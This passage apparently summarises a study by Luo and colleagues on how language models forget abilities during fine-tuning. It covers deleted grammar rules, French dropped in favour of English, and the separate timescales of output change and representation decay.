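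Luo and colleagues also changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of the deleted rules once that probability was low enough. The representations decayed at the same rate, which suggests that noise causes the decay. Fine-tuning on the reduced grammar never uses the deleted rules, so the weights that support them lie in directions where the new task's loss is flat. This reverses the roles of the tasks, because the old abilities now lie in the new task's null space, where nothing preserves them. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values delayed the forgetting and could prevent it, while weight decay, which pulls them towards zero, could speed it up.

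The same order of events appeared in a model pretrained on English and French and then trained only on English. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its representations of French began to degrade only after about 100. When the researchers reintroduced French before that point, the model recovered it at once. When they reintroduced it later, the model relearned it much less readily. In code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, trained to prefer one formatting style, the change in output and the degradation of representations happened on separate timescales only in some cases.
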